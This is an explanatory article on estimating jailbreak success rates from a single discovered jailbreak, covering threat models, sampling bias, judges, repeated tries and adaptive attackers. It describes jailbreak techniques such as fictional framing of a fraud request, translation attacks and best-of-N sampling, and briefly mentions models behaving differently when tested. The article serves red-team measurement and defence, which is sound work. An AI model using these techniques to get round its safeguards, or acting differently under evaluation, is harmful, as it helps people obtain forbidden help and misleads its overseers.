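# Turning a discovered jailbreak into a representative test distribution

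## What a found jailbreak shows and what a rate requires

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request it should refuse. Testers and users find jailbreaks regularly, but one working prompt proves only that the model can fail this way, not how often it does. To estimate a rate, such as "in 3% of cases", testers need to define which cases they mean, draw a sample from them, and count the failures in the sample. The methods for doing this come largely from older fields, such as medical trials and measurement in the social sciences, where researchers also reason from a few observed cases to many unobserved ones.

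### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model is a program that continues text. It is first trained on a very large body of writing to estimate which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. This training doesn't teach it to refuse dangerous requests, so developers add that behavior afterwards.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model example conversations and adjust it until it gives high probability to the example answers. Some of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that when refusals make up about 5% of the examples, the model often answers about 95% of harmful prompts safely. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Earlier scoring depended on whether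 the model had correctly refused, but OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer method that penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and rewards helpfulness in everything the policy allows. A model trained this way may give a partial, harmless answer to a forbidden request, so a tester can no longer assume that every non-refusal is a failure.

Many products also run classifiers alongside the main model. These are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests or outputs and block them. A jailbreak of such a product has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's own training.

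In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models. No method achieved all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct. They warn against treating current methods as a reliable defense.

### Who finds jailbreaks

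Red teams look for jailbreaks as part of their job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities and potential for misuse, and who can adapt their attempts to that system. A red-teamer typically starts from a base request, which is the forbidden request in plain words, and then rewords it or adds text around it until the model complies.

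Other people look for jailbreaks to win prizes. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks a single behavior. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public contest with eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and four winning teams, one of which passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. Ordinary users also find jailbreaks, sometimes by accident, and share them.

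All of these people are searching for failures, or keep only the failures they come across. Dividing the contest's winning prompts by its 300,000 chats would not give the model's failure rate, because the participants were not typical users. They learned from each refusal and changed their next attempt.

### Why the same prompt can work once and fail the next time

At each step of an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token; at higher values, less probable tokens come up more often. The random draws depend on a starting number called a random seed, which is unrelated to the seed prompts explained below. An early token can determine the whole answer, since a reply that opens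 with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this matters for refusals. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, with no jailbreak wording around them, and sent each one 20 times to each of four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker, labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 tries. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in graphics processors and to inconsistency in the judge. In the one model Larsen examined by topic, the labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and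 hardly at all for the few requests about self-harm.

These were small models, and many of the changes were between refusal and a partial answer, so the percentages do not carry over to the largest commercial systems. The same mechanism applies wherever the software samples its outputs at random. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) point out in *The Great Pretender* that a jailbreak that worked once may therefore fail on every later attempt. Each fixed prompt has a probability of success on a single try, and one success shows only that this probability is above zero.

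### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are made up. A company is preparing to release a chat model, Model A. A tester on its red team has a base request for step-by-step help with a kind of consumer fraud, which company policy forbids. Model A refuses the plain request. The tester tries 40 different wordings, once each, and the fortieth works. It presents the request as a scene from a novel in which one character explains the scheme to another, and Model A writes the scene with usable instructions in it.

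The tester's prompt is now a seed, a discovered jailbreak from which the team can derive test prompts. If a colleague moves the scene to a different period, turns the novel into a screenplay or swaps in another forbidden request, the result is a variant. All prompts that rely on the same trick, here fictional framing, make up the seed's family.

The company's managers want to know whether to delay the release, how to tell whether retraining worked if the engineers retrain the model against this trick, and whether Model A is any worse in this respect than Model B, which the company already sells.

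### "It can happen" and "it happens in x% of cases"

The tester has an existence proof. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use that phrase for red teaming that produces examples of bad behavior, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, without trying to count anything. They consider this work valuable in its own right, but they criticize the step that often follows, which is treating the results as a measurement.

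For the claim "Model A can be made to do this", one verified example is close to decisive. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this. If a testing procedure mistakenly reports a harmful output with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies by 1/ε the odds that the model is capable of that output. With a 1% false alarm rate, the odds rise a hundredfold. When the failure is rare, a long run of refusals barely changes these odds, because a capable model would also refuse nearly every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

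The tester has only weak evidence for a frequency claim such as "Model A does this in x% of cases". They could report 100%, because the prompt worked the one time they sent it, or 2.5%, because one of the 40 wordings they tried worked. Both figures accurately describe that afternoon's testing, but the company cannot use either to work out how often fictional framing succeeds, let alone how often its customers would encounter the problem. The tester tried wordings until one worked, and another tester might have found one on the third attempt or given up after the hundredth.

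Kaur's arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing denominator. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of the prompts in some population, and is tested on 520 independently chosen prompts. A result with no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even a single failure favors the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a result with no failures hardly separates them, and a single failure weakly favors the higher rate. One failure can therefore be evidence for either the higher or the lower rate. Determining which requires knowing how many prompts were tried and how they were chosen, and a found jailbreak provides neither in usable form.

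### Samples and populations

In statistics, a population is the whole set of things a claim is about, and a sample is the part that someone has examined. A doctor who wants to know how many patients survive three years on a new drug cannot follow every future patient, so the doctor follows a few hundred and generalizes. Chouldechova and colleagues use this comparison for jailbreak testing. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive, that figure is a fact about those patients. It is an estimate for patients in general only if the patient population is defined and the trial patients resemble it.

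Sampling bias is a systematic difference between a sample and the population it is meant to represent. If a trial recruits only young patients, its survival figure will be too high for everyone else, and recruiting ten times as many young patients won't fix this. Jailbreak tests can be biased in the same way. A seed prompt is included because it worked, and variants with similar wording may also work for that reason, so a test made of them can overstate the success rate of fictional framing in general. The test can also understate the rate, for instance if users have found more effective versions than the company's testers have.

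A sample can even contain items that do not belong to the population. Among 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. In the category on political activities, they judged that only one prompt in ten clearly asked for something that broke the provider's rules. A model that answered the others had not obviously failed, but each answer still raised its unsafety score.

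Kaur lists three conditions for generalizing from a test to real use. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from chance, the test inputs must represent the inputs the model will meet, and good performance must extend beyond the particular prompts in the test. The last condition matters because a model can learn to refuse a known set of prompts but still comply when those prompts are slightly reworded.

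A jailbreak's success rate also depends on what counts as a success, and this choice can affect the rate more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, two of them from 2023. One kind translated the request into a language with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when a judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Those responses contained no refusal phrases, so the first method would count them as successes even though they gave an attacker no help.

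### Who needs the rate

According to Kaur, every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for their decisions. In June 2026, the US government made a decision based on a single finding. Anthropic had released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that government bodies, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 12 the government placed export controls on the model after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it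 shut the model off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access would begin returning the next day.

The argument in between was partly about how much one example should count and partly about whether the researchers had found a jailbreak at all. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, said that Fable 5 had refused to review code for security issues and had then agreed to fix the code, which Moussouris considered "the model working as intended". Simon Willison's weblog collects these remarks. A jailbreak rate depends on what counts as a success, so people who disagree about that will not agree on the rate.

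Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company's repair, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", but it does not define the cases. If they are repeated tries of the Amazon researchers' own prompts, the figure supports a modest conclusion about those prompts. It supports a much stronger conclusion if the cases are a wide range of rewordings by people trying to get through. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and nobody can judge whether that is justified without knowing how much protection it provides.

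Comparing two models also requires rates. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in evaluations that include harmful requests. Such comparisons can be wrong even when both models are given identical prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail exactly half the time, and a judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

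Some decisions can be made without a rate. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The draft allows a higher rating for one sufficiently dangerous output even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. That seems right, because if a single success could do enormous damage, showing that it is possible may be enough to justify action. In the invented example of consumer fraud, the harm of one answer is limited and the remedy would make the model less useful to novelists, so the company has good reason to want the rate.

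### From the seed to a rate

To get that number, the company must first specify which inputs the rate covers, such as all fictional-framing prompts that someone could write or those that its customers send. It then retests the seed to see how reliably it works, and writes down what belongs to the family. Next it generates variants and checks whether they cover the whole family or cluster around the original wording. It weights the variants by real use, because some resemble what people send far more than others. A judge of known accuracy labels the responses, and the company counts the successes and reports the uncertainty. If it wants to know about persistent attackers or millions of conversations, it has to extrapolate from single tries to many. Finally, it compares the predicted rate with the rate after release, since users may behave differently from the test and a model may respond differently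 when it recognizes that it is being tested.

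## Stating which population the rate describes

When the company tests Model A, it will get a result such as "the jailbreak succeeded on 30 of 100 requests". Statisticians call this result an estimate, and they call the unknown quantity it approximates the estimand. Here the estimand is the rate the company would find if it could try every request it cares about, under the conditions it cares about, and judge every answer correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates means comparing their estimands, and they found that published jailbreak studies often leave the estimands unclear.

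The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction for AI tests in general. Its *New Report* (February 2026) separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The wider figure is less certain because it also depends on which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test while the evidence that they differ beyond it is weak. NIST leaves the choice between the two measures to the evaluator, who should state it.

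### Success criteria, requests and conditions

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Chouldechova and colleagues use a probabilistic threat model, M = (s, D, C), to define the estimand of a jailbreak test.

The success criterion, s, is a rule that takes a base request and a response and returns 1 if the response is something the developer wants to prevent, and 0 otherwise. The paper calls it an oracle, meaning the verdict of an expert who applies the policy without error. A real judge only approximates it. The rule compares the response with the base request and ignores any wording the attacker put around that request. In the invented example, Model A's scene counts as a success if a reader could use it to commit the fraud. If the character only hints at how the scheme works, the scene scores 0, even though Model A wrote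 exactly what the prompt asked for. Precision alone doesn't make a criterion good. The paper gives the example of a rule that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus", which would be perfectly precise but have nothing to do with safety.

The goal distribution, D, defines which base requests the rate covers and how likely each one is. Suppose the company's policy lists two kinds of consumer fraud, and fictional framing works on 50% of requests for the first kind and 10% of requests for the second. If D gives both kinds equal weight, the rate is 30%. If D instead matches the fraud requests customers send, and 90% of those are of the second kind, the rate is 14%, even though Model A's behavior is the same.

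The conditions, C, cover everything else that affects the attacker's chances, including their method, resources and information. For Model A, the company might specify an attacker who sends one fictional-framing prompt to the release version with its normal settings, reads one response and does not revise the prompt.

With all three fixed, the estimand in the simplest case is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ],

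where P is a base request drawn at random from D, τ is the jailbreak wording that the attacker adds, and L is the model. In words, α is the chance that the model's response to the reworded request gives the attacker what the original request asked for. In the formal definition, D ranges over base requests only, and the choice of τ falls under the conditions. A company that starts from a seed has to spell out that choice too, because a rate for "fictional framing" depends on which fictional framings it averages over.

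### When the test requests do not fit the definition

Writing down D is of little use if the test requests do not belong to it. Chouldechova and colleagues audited 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who had reported that success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were highest, at over 80%, for political activities, even though OpenAI banned them. The auditors checked the ten prompts in that category against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. One prompt clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two clearly broke no rule.

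The most common problem was that a prompt asked whether the model could do something forbidden but didn't give it enough detail to do it. One asked if the model could generate policy proposals for a candidate, but named neither the candidate nor the policies. The auditors checked sample answers from Llama 3, which responded to this prompt by asking for more information. The prompt they considered a clear violation asked about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. The figure of over 80% is therefore weak evidence of how readily the two GPT models would have helped with a prohibited campaign.

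Even without a jailbreak, the 160 requests "succeeded" on 31% to 52% of tries, depending on the model, and on more than 80% in some categories, which was an earlier sign that something was wrong with the list. The company can run the same check by first sending Model A its fraud requests without the jailbreak. If Model A answers many of them, either its refusal training has a gap or the requests aren't actually forbidden, and someone has to read them to find out which.

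Success rates are also hard to compare between topics. If a jailbreak works on 60% of fraud requests and 20% of weapons requests, the model may be worse at refusing fraud requests, or those requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They consider the comparison sound when each set of requests reflects what users actually send, because the two rates then describe how often the model complies with requests on each topic in ordinary use.

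### Share of attacks or share of goals

Most published attack success rates are the share of base requests for which the attacker eventually got what they wanted, though the term suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers also differ in how many tries they allow. Chouldechova and colleagues show the consequences using a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from that year. Huang and colleagues' own attack varied the model's sampling settings without changing the request, and its reported success rate was 0.89. The other attack searched for a string of characters to add to the request, and its reported rate was 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

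For that method, they had collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the other method, they had generated only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the first method would have scored well even if it barely affected the model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They suggest that a fairer test would have given the second method 392 tries as well, using strings that its search had produced along the way.

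They then checked whether the settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. For the 13B model, the chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature across the whole range. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above it, and a request needed only one success in 49 tries to count.

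In a further experiment, they sent the 160 requests from the audited list to Llama 2 7B Chat unmodified, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The auditors also dispute that these requests are harmful, and part of the 83% probably reflects answers that no policy required the model to withhold.

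In the study that compared eight kinds of jailbreak, Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar with 50 requests from another collection. They sent each plain request 100 times to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Every request succeeded at least once by the refusal-phrase check, and half did under the stricter judge. Some responses were incoherent or off topic. In another experiment, on the model Vicuna, repeated rewriting of the request beat a nested-fiction jailbreak by 32 percentage points when rewriting could use up to 25 responses and nested fiction only one. When both could use at most five, rewriting lost by 50 points. The researchers also changed the structure of the rewriting search, so they cannot attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses.

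The percentages will differ for current models, but they will also depend on the number of tries allowed. A rate for Model A therefore has to come with the number of tries per request and the rule for combining their results.

### Four populations for one jailbreak

Suppose Model A is now on sale, and the company knows from its records that 2 of every 100,000 conversations contain a fictional-framing attempt and that 30% of those attempts succeed. Another 38 conversations per 100,000 contain some other kind of jailbreak attempt. Of all 40 attempts, 4 succeed. The company has also hired a specialist, who gets a forbidden answer to 95% of base requests when allowed 200 tries at each, using any trick.

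| Population | Rate for Model A (invented) | What the rate helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 0.6 successes with fictional framing per 100,000 | How much harm this trick does at present |
| All jailbreak attempts | 10% succeed | How well the defenses hold against the current mix of attempts |
| Attempts that use this family | 30% succeed | Whether retraining against fictional framing has worked |
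| Moves open to a determined attacker | 95% of base requests within 200 tries | Whether the model can be trusted with information that must not get out |

The 0.6 comes from multiplying 2 by 30%. As a percentage of conversations it is 0.0006%, which is 50,000 times smaller than the 30% per attempt, though both figures describe the same events. A critic of the company could quote the 30% and its press office could quote the 0.0006%, and both would be accurate.

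The rate over all conversations depends on both how often customers try the jailbreak and how often it works. If Model B's customers try fictional framing in 20 of every 100,000 conversations and succeed 3% of the time, Model B has 0.6 successes per 100,000 conversations, the same as Model A, even though attempts on Model A succeed ten times as often. The managers need the rate per attempt to learn which model refuses better. If they want to know which product currently helps more people commit fraud, the two are equal, provided they have the same number of conversations.

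A single safety document can contain rates for several populations. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one set of tests uses difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A second set uses fixed jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. For half of these prompts, the attacker model played no part in producing GPT-6 Astra's training data. In a third set, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withholds unsafe help in all n. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect the product. Each result can help compare models, but none is the rate at which ChatGPT users succeed with jailbreaks.

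The determined attacker differs from the other three cases because there are no frequencies to average over. The rate depends on the best attack available, and "best" can be defined in more than one way. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines three measures of vulnerability: the average over a distribution of attacks, the result of the best fixed attack, and the result when the attacker picks the best attack for each input. Suppose there are ten base requests and three fictional framings, and each combination either always works or never does. The novel works on requests 1 to 4, the screenplay on 4 to 6, and the fairy tale on 7 and 8. The average over the 30 combinations is 30%. The best single framing, the novel, works on 40% of the requests, and no weighting of the three framings can bring the average above that. An attacker who chooses a framing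 to suit each request succeeds on 80%.

Researchers often publish only the 40%, the success rate of the best single configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts this as one valid threat model but finds it incomplete. In two families of jailbreaks, the best configuration failed on requests that other configurations of the same attack succeeded on. A developer who blocked only the reported configuration would still have been vulnerable to the others on those requests.

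### Whether attacks have a distribution at all

All the averages so far assume that attempts arrive in a stable pattern. But attackers may adapt to the defenses or even to the published rate, so a skeptic can reasonably say there is no true distribution of attacks for a test to represent.

Risk analysts had this dispute over terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security was using a formula that multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds if it occurs and by the damage. The first two factors correspond to the company's 2 attempts per 100,000 and its 30%. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that such probabilities make sense for earthquakes and equipment failures but are unjustified in general for opponents who do their own research. If attackers read the defender's ranking of likely attacks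 and avoid the ones at the top, the ranking becomes inaccurate.

They also objected to the phrase "given that it occurs". Suppose an attacker strikes only on days when the chance of success is at least p. A patient attacker sets p high, waits longer and succeeds in a larger share of attacks against the same defenses. The same can happen with jailbreaks. Someone who tests prompts on a freely downloadable model, and sends Model A only the ones that worked there, will probably succeed in a larger share of attempts on Model A than someone who sends it every idea directly. The company's 30% would rise if more of its attackers prepared this way, even if Model A stayed the same.

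Another of their examples concerns past data, with invented counts of successful attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups. It looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made most of the attempts with it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defenses against A. If the new defenses push everyone toward B, each group will succeed about twice as often as it did with A. Fictional framing could look weak in Model A's records for the same reason, if beginners favor it and experts have so far preferred something else.

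Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula, answered that intelligence analysts, when estimating these probabilities, do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have.

Repetition makes the problem worse for machine learning systems. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considered an image classifier that gets 2% of ordinary pictures wrong. An attacker who may submit 10,000 pictures needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and can then submit that picture repeatedly, which raises the error rate to 99.51%. Random outputs make this harder but don't prevent it, because the attacker can track how often each input works and settle on a good one. Against Model A, an attacker who finds a variant that works 80% of the time and keeps sending it will succeed 80%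 of the time, whatever the family's average. Goodfellow took the basic strategy from Gilmer and colleagues, who called it the test set attack. Their *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) cites an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model erred on fewer than one in a hundred million ordinary test inputs.

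This is a strong objection to treating the 30% or the 0.6 as a forecast, but a weaker one to treating them as a description of the past. Model A had a finite number of conversations last month, and a definite share of them contained fictional framing, whatever people's reasons for using it. Attackers also don't all adapt equally. Someone who pastes in a prompt from a forum and gives up after one refusal is closer to a random event than to a terrorist planning an operation.

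How much attackers can adapt also depends on the product, as two of Goodfellow's examples show. An intruder who tries to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest with every failure, so a low average error rate deters intruders unless they can get a copy of the system and practice at home. Someone trying to get a fake image past an online detector can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes. A chat product that anyone can use without an account is more like the online detector. The average is more useful for a product that verifies its customers and suspends them after a few suspicious requests, because failed attempts are risky there too.

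### A rate under stated conditions

The company can avoid predicting what attackers will do by making the rate conditional. It might state that if someone takes a base request from a given list, puts it into a fictional framing chosen by a given procedure, and sends it once to the release version of Model A, the chance of success is 30%. Whether this statement is true doesn't depend on what attackers choose to do. Car makers similarly report how a car fares in a collision at a set speed and angle, without predicting how its buyers will drive.

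*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, argues that a claim about an attack is meaningful only under an explicit threat model. For tests with adaptive attackers, it lists conditions that must be made explicit, including the defense configuration, the model version, the number of queries and what the attacker can observe. The list applies to chat models with little change.

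A conditional rate alone isn't enough to estimate how much harm to expect. The company must multiply it by the number of attempts, which can change overnight. If a popular post about fictional framing raises attempts from 2 to 50 per 100,000 conversations, successes rise from 0.6 to 15 while the conditional rate stays at 30%. The estimate can also be wrong if people switch tricks. Suppose retraining cuts the success rate of fictional framing to 3%. At 2 attempts per 100,000 conversations, the company would predict 0.06 successes, but if the same people switch to another trick that works 20% of the time, there will be 0.4.

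A conditional rate also places no upper limit on how often a determined attacker can succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore rules out using a test with fixed attacks to claim robustness against attackers who know the defense or can keep trying.

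The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is harder to measure, because a study can change the population along with the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that had done well against fixed ones. But the researchers measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

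Brown and Cox recommend planning for a range of possible attackers instead of using one set of probabilities. In one of their examples, a terrorist can choose between plot A, with a 30% chance of success, and plot B, with 60%. A defender who expects the terrorist to pick B will spend the whole budget on B and save an expected 540,000 lives. But if the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work, he has a 40% chance of switching to A, and splitting the budget would save an expected 576,000.

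The company's engineers face a similar choice between training Model A only against fictional framing and spreading their effort over several tricks. They can calculate the outcome of each option for users who never change their prompt, users who reword it ten times, and users who switch to another trick as soon as this one stops working. If the same option is best for all three groups, the company does not need to know how large each group is. If the best option differs between groups, the company has to find out their sizes or choose the option whose worst outcome is most acceptable to it.

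## Retesting the found prompt and defining its family

The tester's single success gives the novel scene a success rate of 100%, which can only overstate how well it works. Before deriving test prompts from the scene, the company should send it many more times and find out which of its features matter.

### Lucky prompts

Suppose a red team writes 1,000 candidate prompts, each with a 1% chance of success on any try. The team tries each prompt once and records the ten or so that succeed as jailbreaks. If it then sends each of those another 100 times, only about 1% of the tries will succeed, because the recorded prompts were no better than the rest.

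This is an example of regression to the mean. Items selected for an extreme result that was partly luck tend to score closer to the average the next time. Here the differences were entirely luck, so the success rate falls back to 1%. It would fall less if some prompts really were better. Suppose 990 candidates have a 1% chance of success and ten have a 50% chance. Trying each once will yield about ten successes from the weak group and five from the strong one. These 15 prompts will succeed on about 17% of retests. In general, if p is a candidate's success probability, the expected retest rate is the average of p² divided by the average of p across all candidates, because a prompt's chance of being found is p.

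*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) used an automated search to find prompts that worked on models of its time, then sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. On average, text prompts succeeded on only 30% of these tries, image prompts on 25% and audio prompts on 15%.

Geneticists call this problem the winner's curse. When they look for gene variants linked to a trait, they keep those that pass a strict statistical threshold. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* repeatedly split one large data set at random and found that some variants' links to body mass index looked up to five times as strong in the samples where they passed the threshold as they did on average. For the variants with the strongest evidence, the overestimate was below 25%. Likewise, the measured success rate of a jailbreak that works almost every time should fall only slightly on retesting.

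Even when Model A refuses reliably, a rare success can come from a good prompt or from a lucky try with a poor one, and only more tries can show which. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains that psychologists make a mistake similar to assuming the prompt must be strong when they find a significant result in a small study and take it as especially convincing because the study was unlikely to find anything.

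Large contests produce many such prompts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public prompt injection contest with 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats, about one in 31. Anyone who uses the successful attacks as seeds will include an unknown number that succeeded by luck.

The overstatement returns if a team retests several prompts and reports only the best. Suppose it sends the ten lucky prompts from the first example 20 more times each. There is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds again, and that prompt will appear to work at least 5% of the time, five times its true rate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. When the models reused the same 16 test items for every choice, the final instructions scored 13 to 20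 percentage points higher on those items than on items not used for selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Measuring the improvement on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The company should likewise choose its seed first, then estimate the seed's success rate only from tries made afterward.

### What randomness does to published results

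*The Great Pretender* examines why an attack method with a published success rate of 80% may produce a prompt that works on only 5 of 10 tries. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attack methods against five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five random seeds and two sizes of the judge model Llama Guard. They varied the temperatures of the model and the judge. Most studies count a prompt as a success after one harmful verdict, but the researchers also varied the number of harmful verdicts in a row, k, that they required.

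Raising k, the number of verdicts per prompt, from 1 to 10 in the final evaluation lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, although the abstract gives a maximum of 30. One method fell from 96% to 80%. The drop seems to measure how inconsistent the judge is rather than how reliably the prompts work, because it disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. If the model had written a new answer for each verdict, some answers would probably have been safer than others and the rate would still have fallen, so the ten verdicts seem to concern a single answer.

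Another of their experiments is more relevant to choosing seeds. Attack methods normally keep a prompt after one response to it is judged harmful. When the researchers required ten harmful verdicts in a row, resending the prompt each time, the prompts that passed had success rates 12 to 30 percentage points higher under the strict final evaluation. The experiment used open models with relatively weak safety training, and at least some of the results came from only ten prompts, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The company can still apply the idea with little effort by retesting a seed before building anything on it.

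Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated, and that an attack reported at 70% might come out at 50% or 85% when someone repeats the study. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Jailbreak Foundry* and found little inflation. They had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks and run each one under settings matched to its paper. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 points. The 0.26-point average is probably a little too high, because the system made an extra round of corrections only when a result was more than 10 points below the published rate. Reproduction also depended on details missing from the papers. For five of the attacks, the average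 success rate was 86.3% when the agents could read the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A method that searches until it finds a working prompt will usually find one again when another team reruns it, so its overall success rate can be reproducible even if many of the prompts it finds would fail on a second try. The company has a single prompt and no search method, so it needs to know how often that prompt works.

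### Repeating the seed

The team first fixes and records the test conditions: the model version, the date, the temperature, any active classifiers, the judge's version, instructions and temperature, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested ordinary role instructions that users had shared online. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised jailbreak success by 50 points, while a code optimization role lowered it by 10. The date matters because developers change their products. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports that one attack's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% after its prompts became public, probably because of safety patches.

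The team then sends the seed prompt perhaps 100 times, each in a new conversation. The tries must be independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 apparent tries were one try repeated, because the prompt never changed and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Reading the stored answers did not reveal the mistake, since every one was genuine. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and ran everything again.

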